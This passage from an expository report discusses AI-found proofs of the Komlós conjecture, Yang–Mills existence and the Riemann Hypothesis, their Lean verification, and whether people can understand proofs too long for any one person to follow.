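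The second proof is of the Komlós conjecture, which dates from the early 1980s and concerns dividing things into two balanced groups. Suppose each item comes with a list of numbers whose squares add up to at most 1. According to the conjecture, we can always divide the items so that the two groups' totals differ by at most some constant C in every entry, however many items there are and however long the lists. Hollom (2026), in *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly*, recounts that an AI research agent found the first proof, which relied on many advanced mathematical tools and gave a C of about 7.5.

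Simpler versions soon followed, and Hollom explains the most elementary one, by Karingula and Lovett. Each list is a vector, with a plus sign if its item goes into the first group and a minus sign if it goes into the second. The difference between the groups' totals is a sum such as v₁ − v₂ + v₃, and the task is to choose signs that put the sum inside a cube of fixed size around zero.

The proof uses weight spread through the cube, with its average position at zero, instead of a single point. It takes the vectors one at a time. Moving a fifth of the weight by five times a vector shifts the average by exactly that vector, and the direction of the move decides the sign. No weight leaves the cube, so the average can't leave it either. After the last vector, the average is one of the signed sums, so that sum lies in the cube. The difficulty is ensuring that enough weight always has room to move.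 To do this, the proof reserves nearly half of the weight for each vector in advance, in positions from which it can move along that vector one way or the other.

Hollom's simpler proof gives a weaker result, with a C of about 31, much as Browne's simple method with queen against rook took more moves than necessary. All the follow-up work that Hollom describes, including better constants, the elementary proof and two other expositions, appeared within thirty days. Some of it used AI, so people did not digest the proof entirely on their own. Hollom tries to motivate the ideas so thoroughly that readers could fill in the details without looking at the proof, which is close to this report's test for grasping.

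These two successes support the shared-knowledge view, but they were probably among the easier cases, because the first proofs experts finish working through are short and close to what they know.

### Seventeen million lines

Other proofs are far longer. In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Proving this is the first half of another Millennium Prize Problem. Five outside physicists confirmed that the Lean version, about a million lines long, addresses the right problem, and they accepted the result on 10 November. The written proof is 1,147 pages long, and the physicists said "we do not claim to fully understand" it, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

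The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint that Balaban's program had no obvious obstacle but was very complicated, and that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. If he is right, people had the concepts they needed to find the proof but lacked the time and enough researchers.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. He published about 17 million lines of Lean without an accompanying paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that within two days Lean's own checker and four independently written kernels had accepted the proof, though some further checks were still running. Volunteers had also confirmed that the final statement matches the Riemann Hypothesis as stated in Lean's standard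 library. The organizations behind Lean and the library declared "full confidence" in the proof.

Alpöge's four-page note gives the starting idea, which comes from a method Sergei Stepanov used for a related problem about curves. To put an upper limit on the number of solutions of an equation, Stepanov built a polynomial with a zero repeated many times at each solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a zero repeated ten times, there are at most 100 solutions. Repeated zeros have no obvious counterpart for the Riemann Hypothesis. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating them with a long chain of operations called theta lifts, which turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another.

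People therefore roughly understand the strategy and have a guarantee that every step is valid, but they don't understand most of how the steps carry out the strategy. Maier writes that nobody can explain the proof from end to end, and Alpöge admits that he has not mastered large parts of it.

One person reading the code at ten seconds a line, for eight hours every day, would need about 16 years to finish, which is less time than it would take to check the queen-against-rook table by hand. A thousand mathematicians who divided the code among themselves could finish in about six days. Each could confirm that their own 17,000 lines were valid, and together they would have read every step of the proof. But none of them would have followed the proof, and they would probably understand no better than before why the Riemann Hypothesis is true.

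This shows that the shared-knowledge view is ambiguous. Even if anyone can follow each step of a proof, it may be that no one has followed them all, and a person who had might still not grasp the result. This can also happen with proofs written by humans. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large area of algebra, took many mathematicians years and fills tens of thousands of pages. Quanta Magazine reports that no human had fully understood it when the company Axiom Math produced a formal version in November 2026. The company found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable.

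Alpöge says his code contains a lot of obvious garbage, so its length also exaggerates the difficulty. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London expects that mathematicians working together could reduce the proof to fewer than 10,000 readable pages, and perhaps fewer than 1,000, according to WIRED's *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London called the proof largely a victory for human mathematics because it rests on structures that people built, 72news.ru reports. Both remarks suggest a capacity gap that people could narrow, though neither mathematician had yet seen a readable version.

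There may also be a human proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that mathematicians are working through a 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who wrote it without AI. If the draft is correct, people could learn from it why the hypothesis is true without understanding how Claude's proof works.
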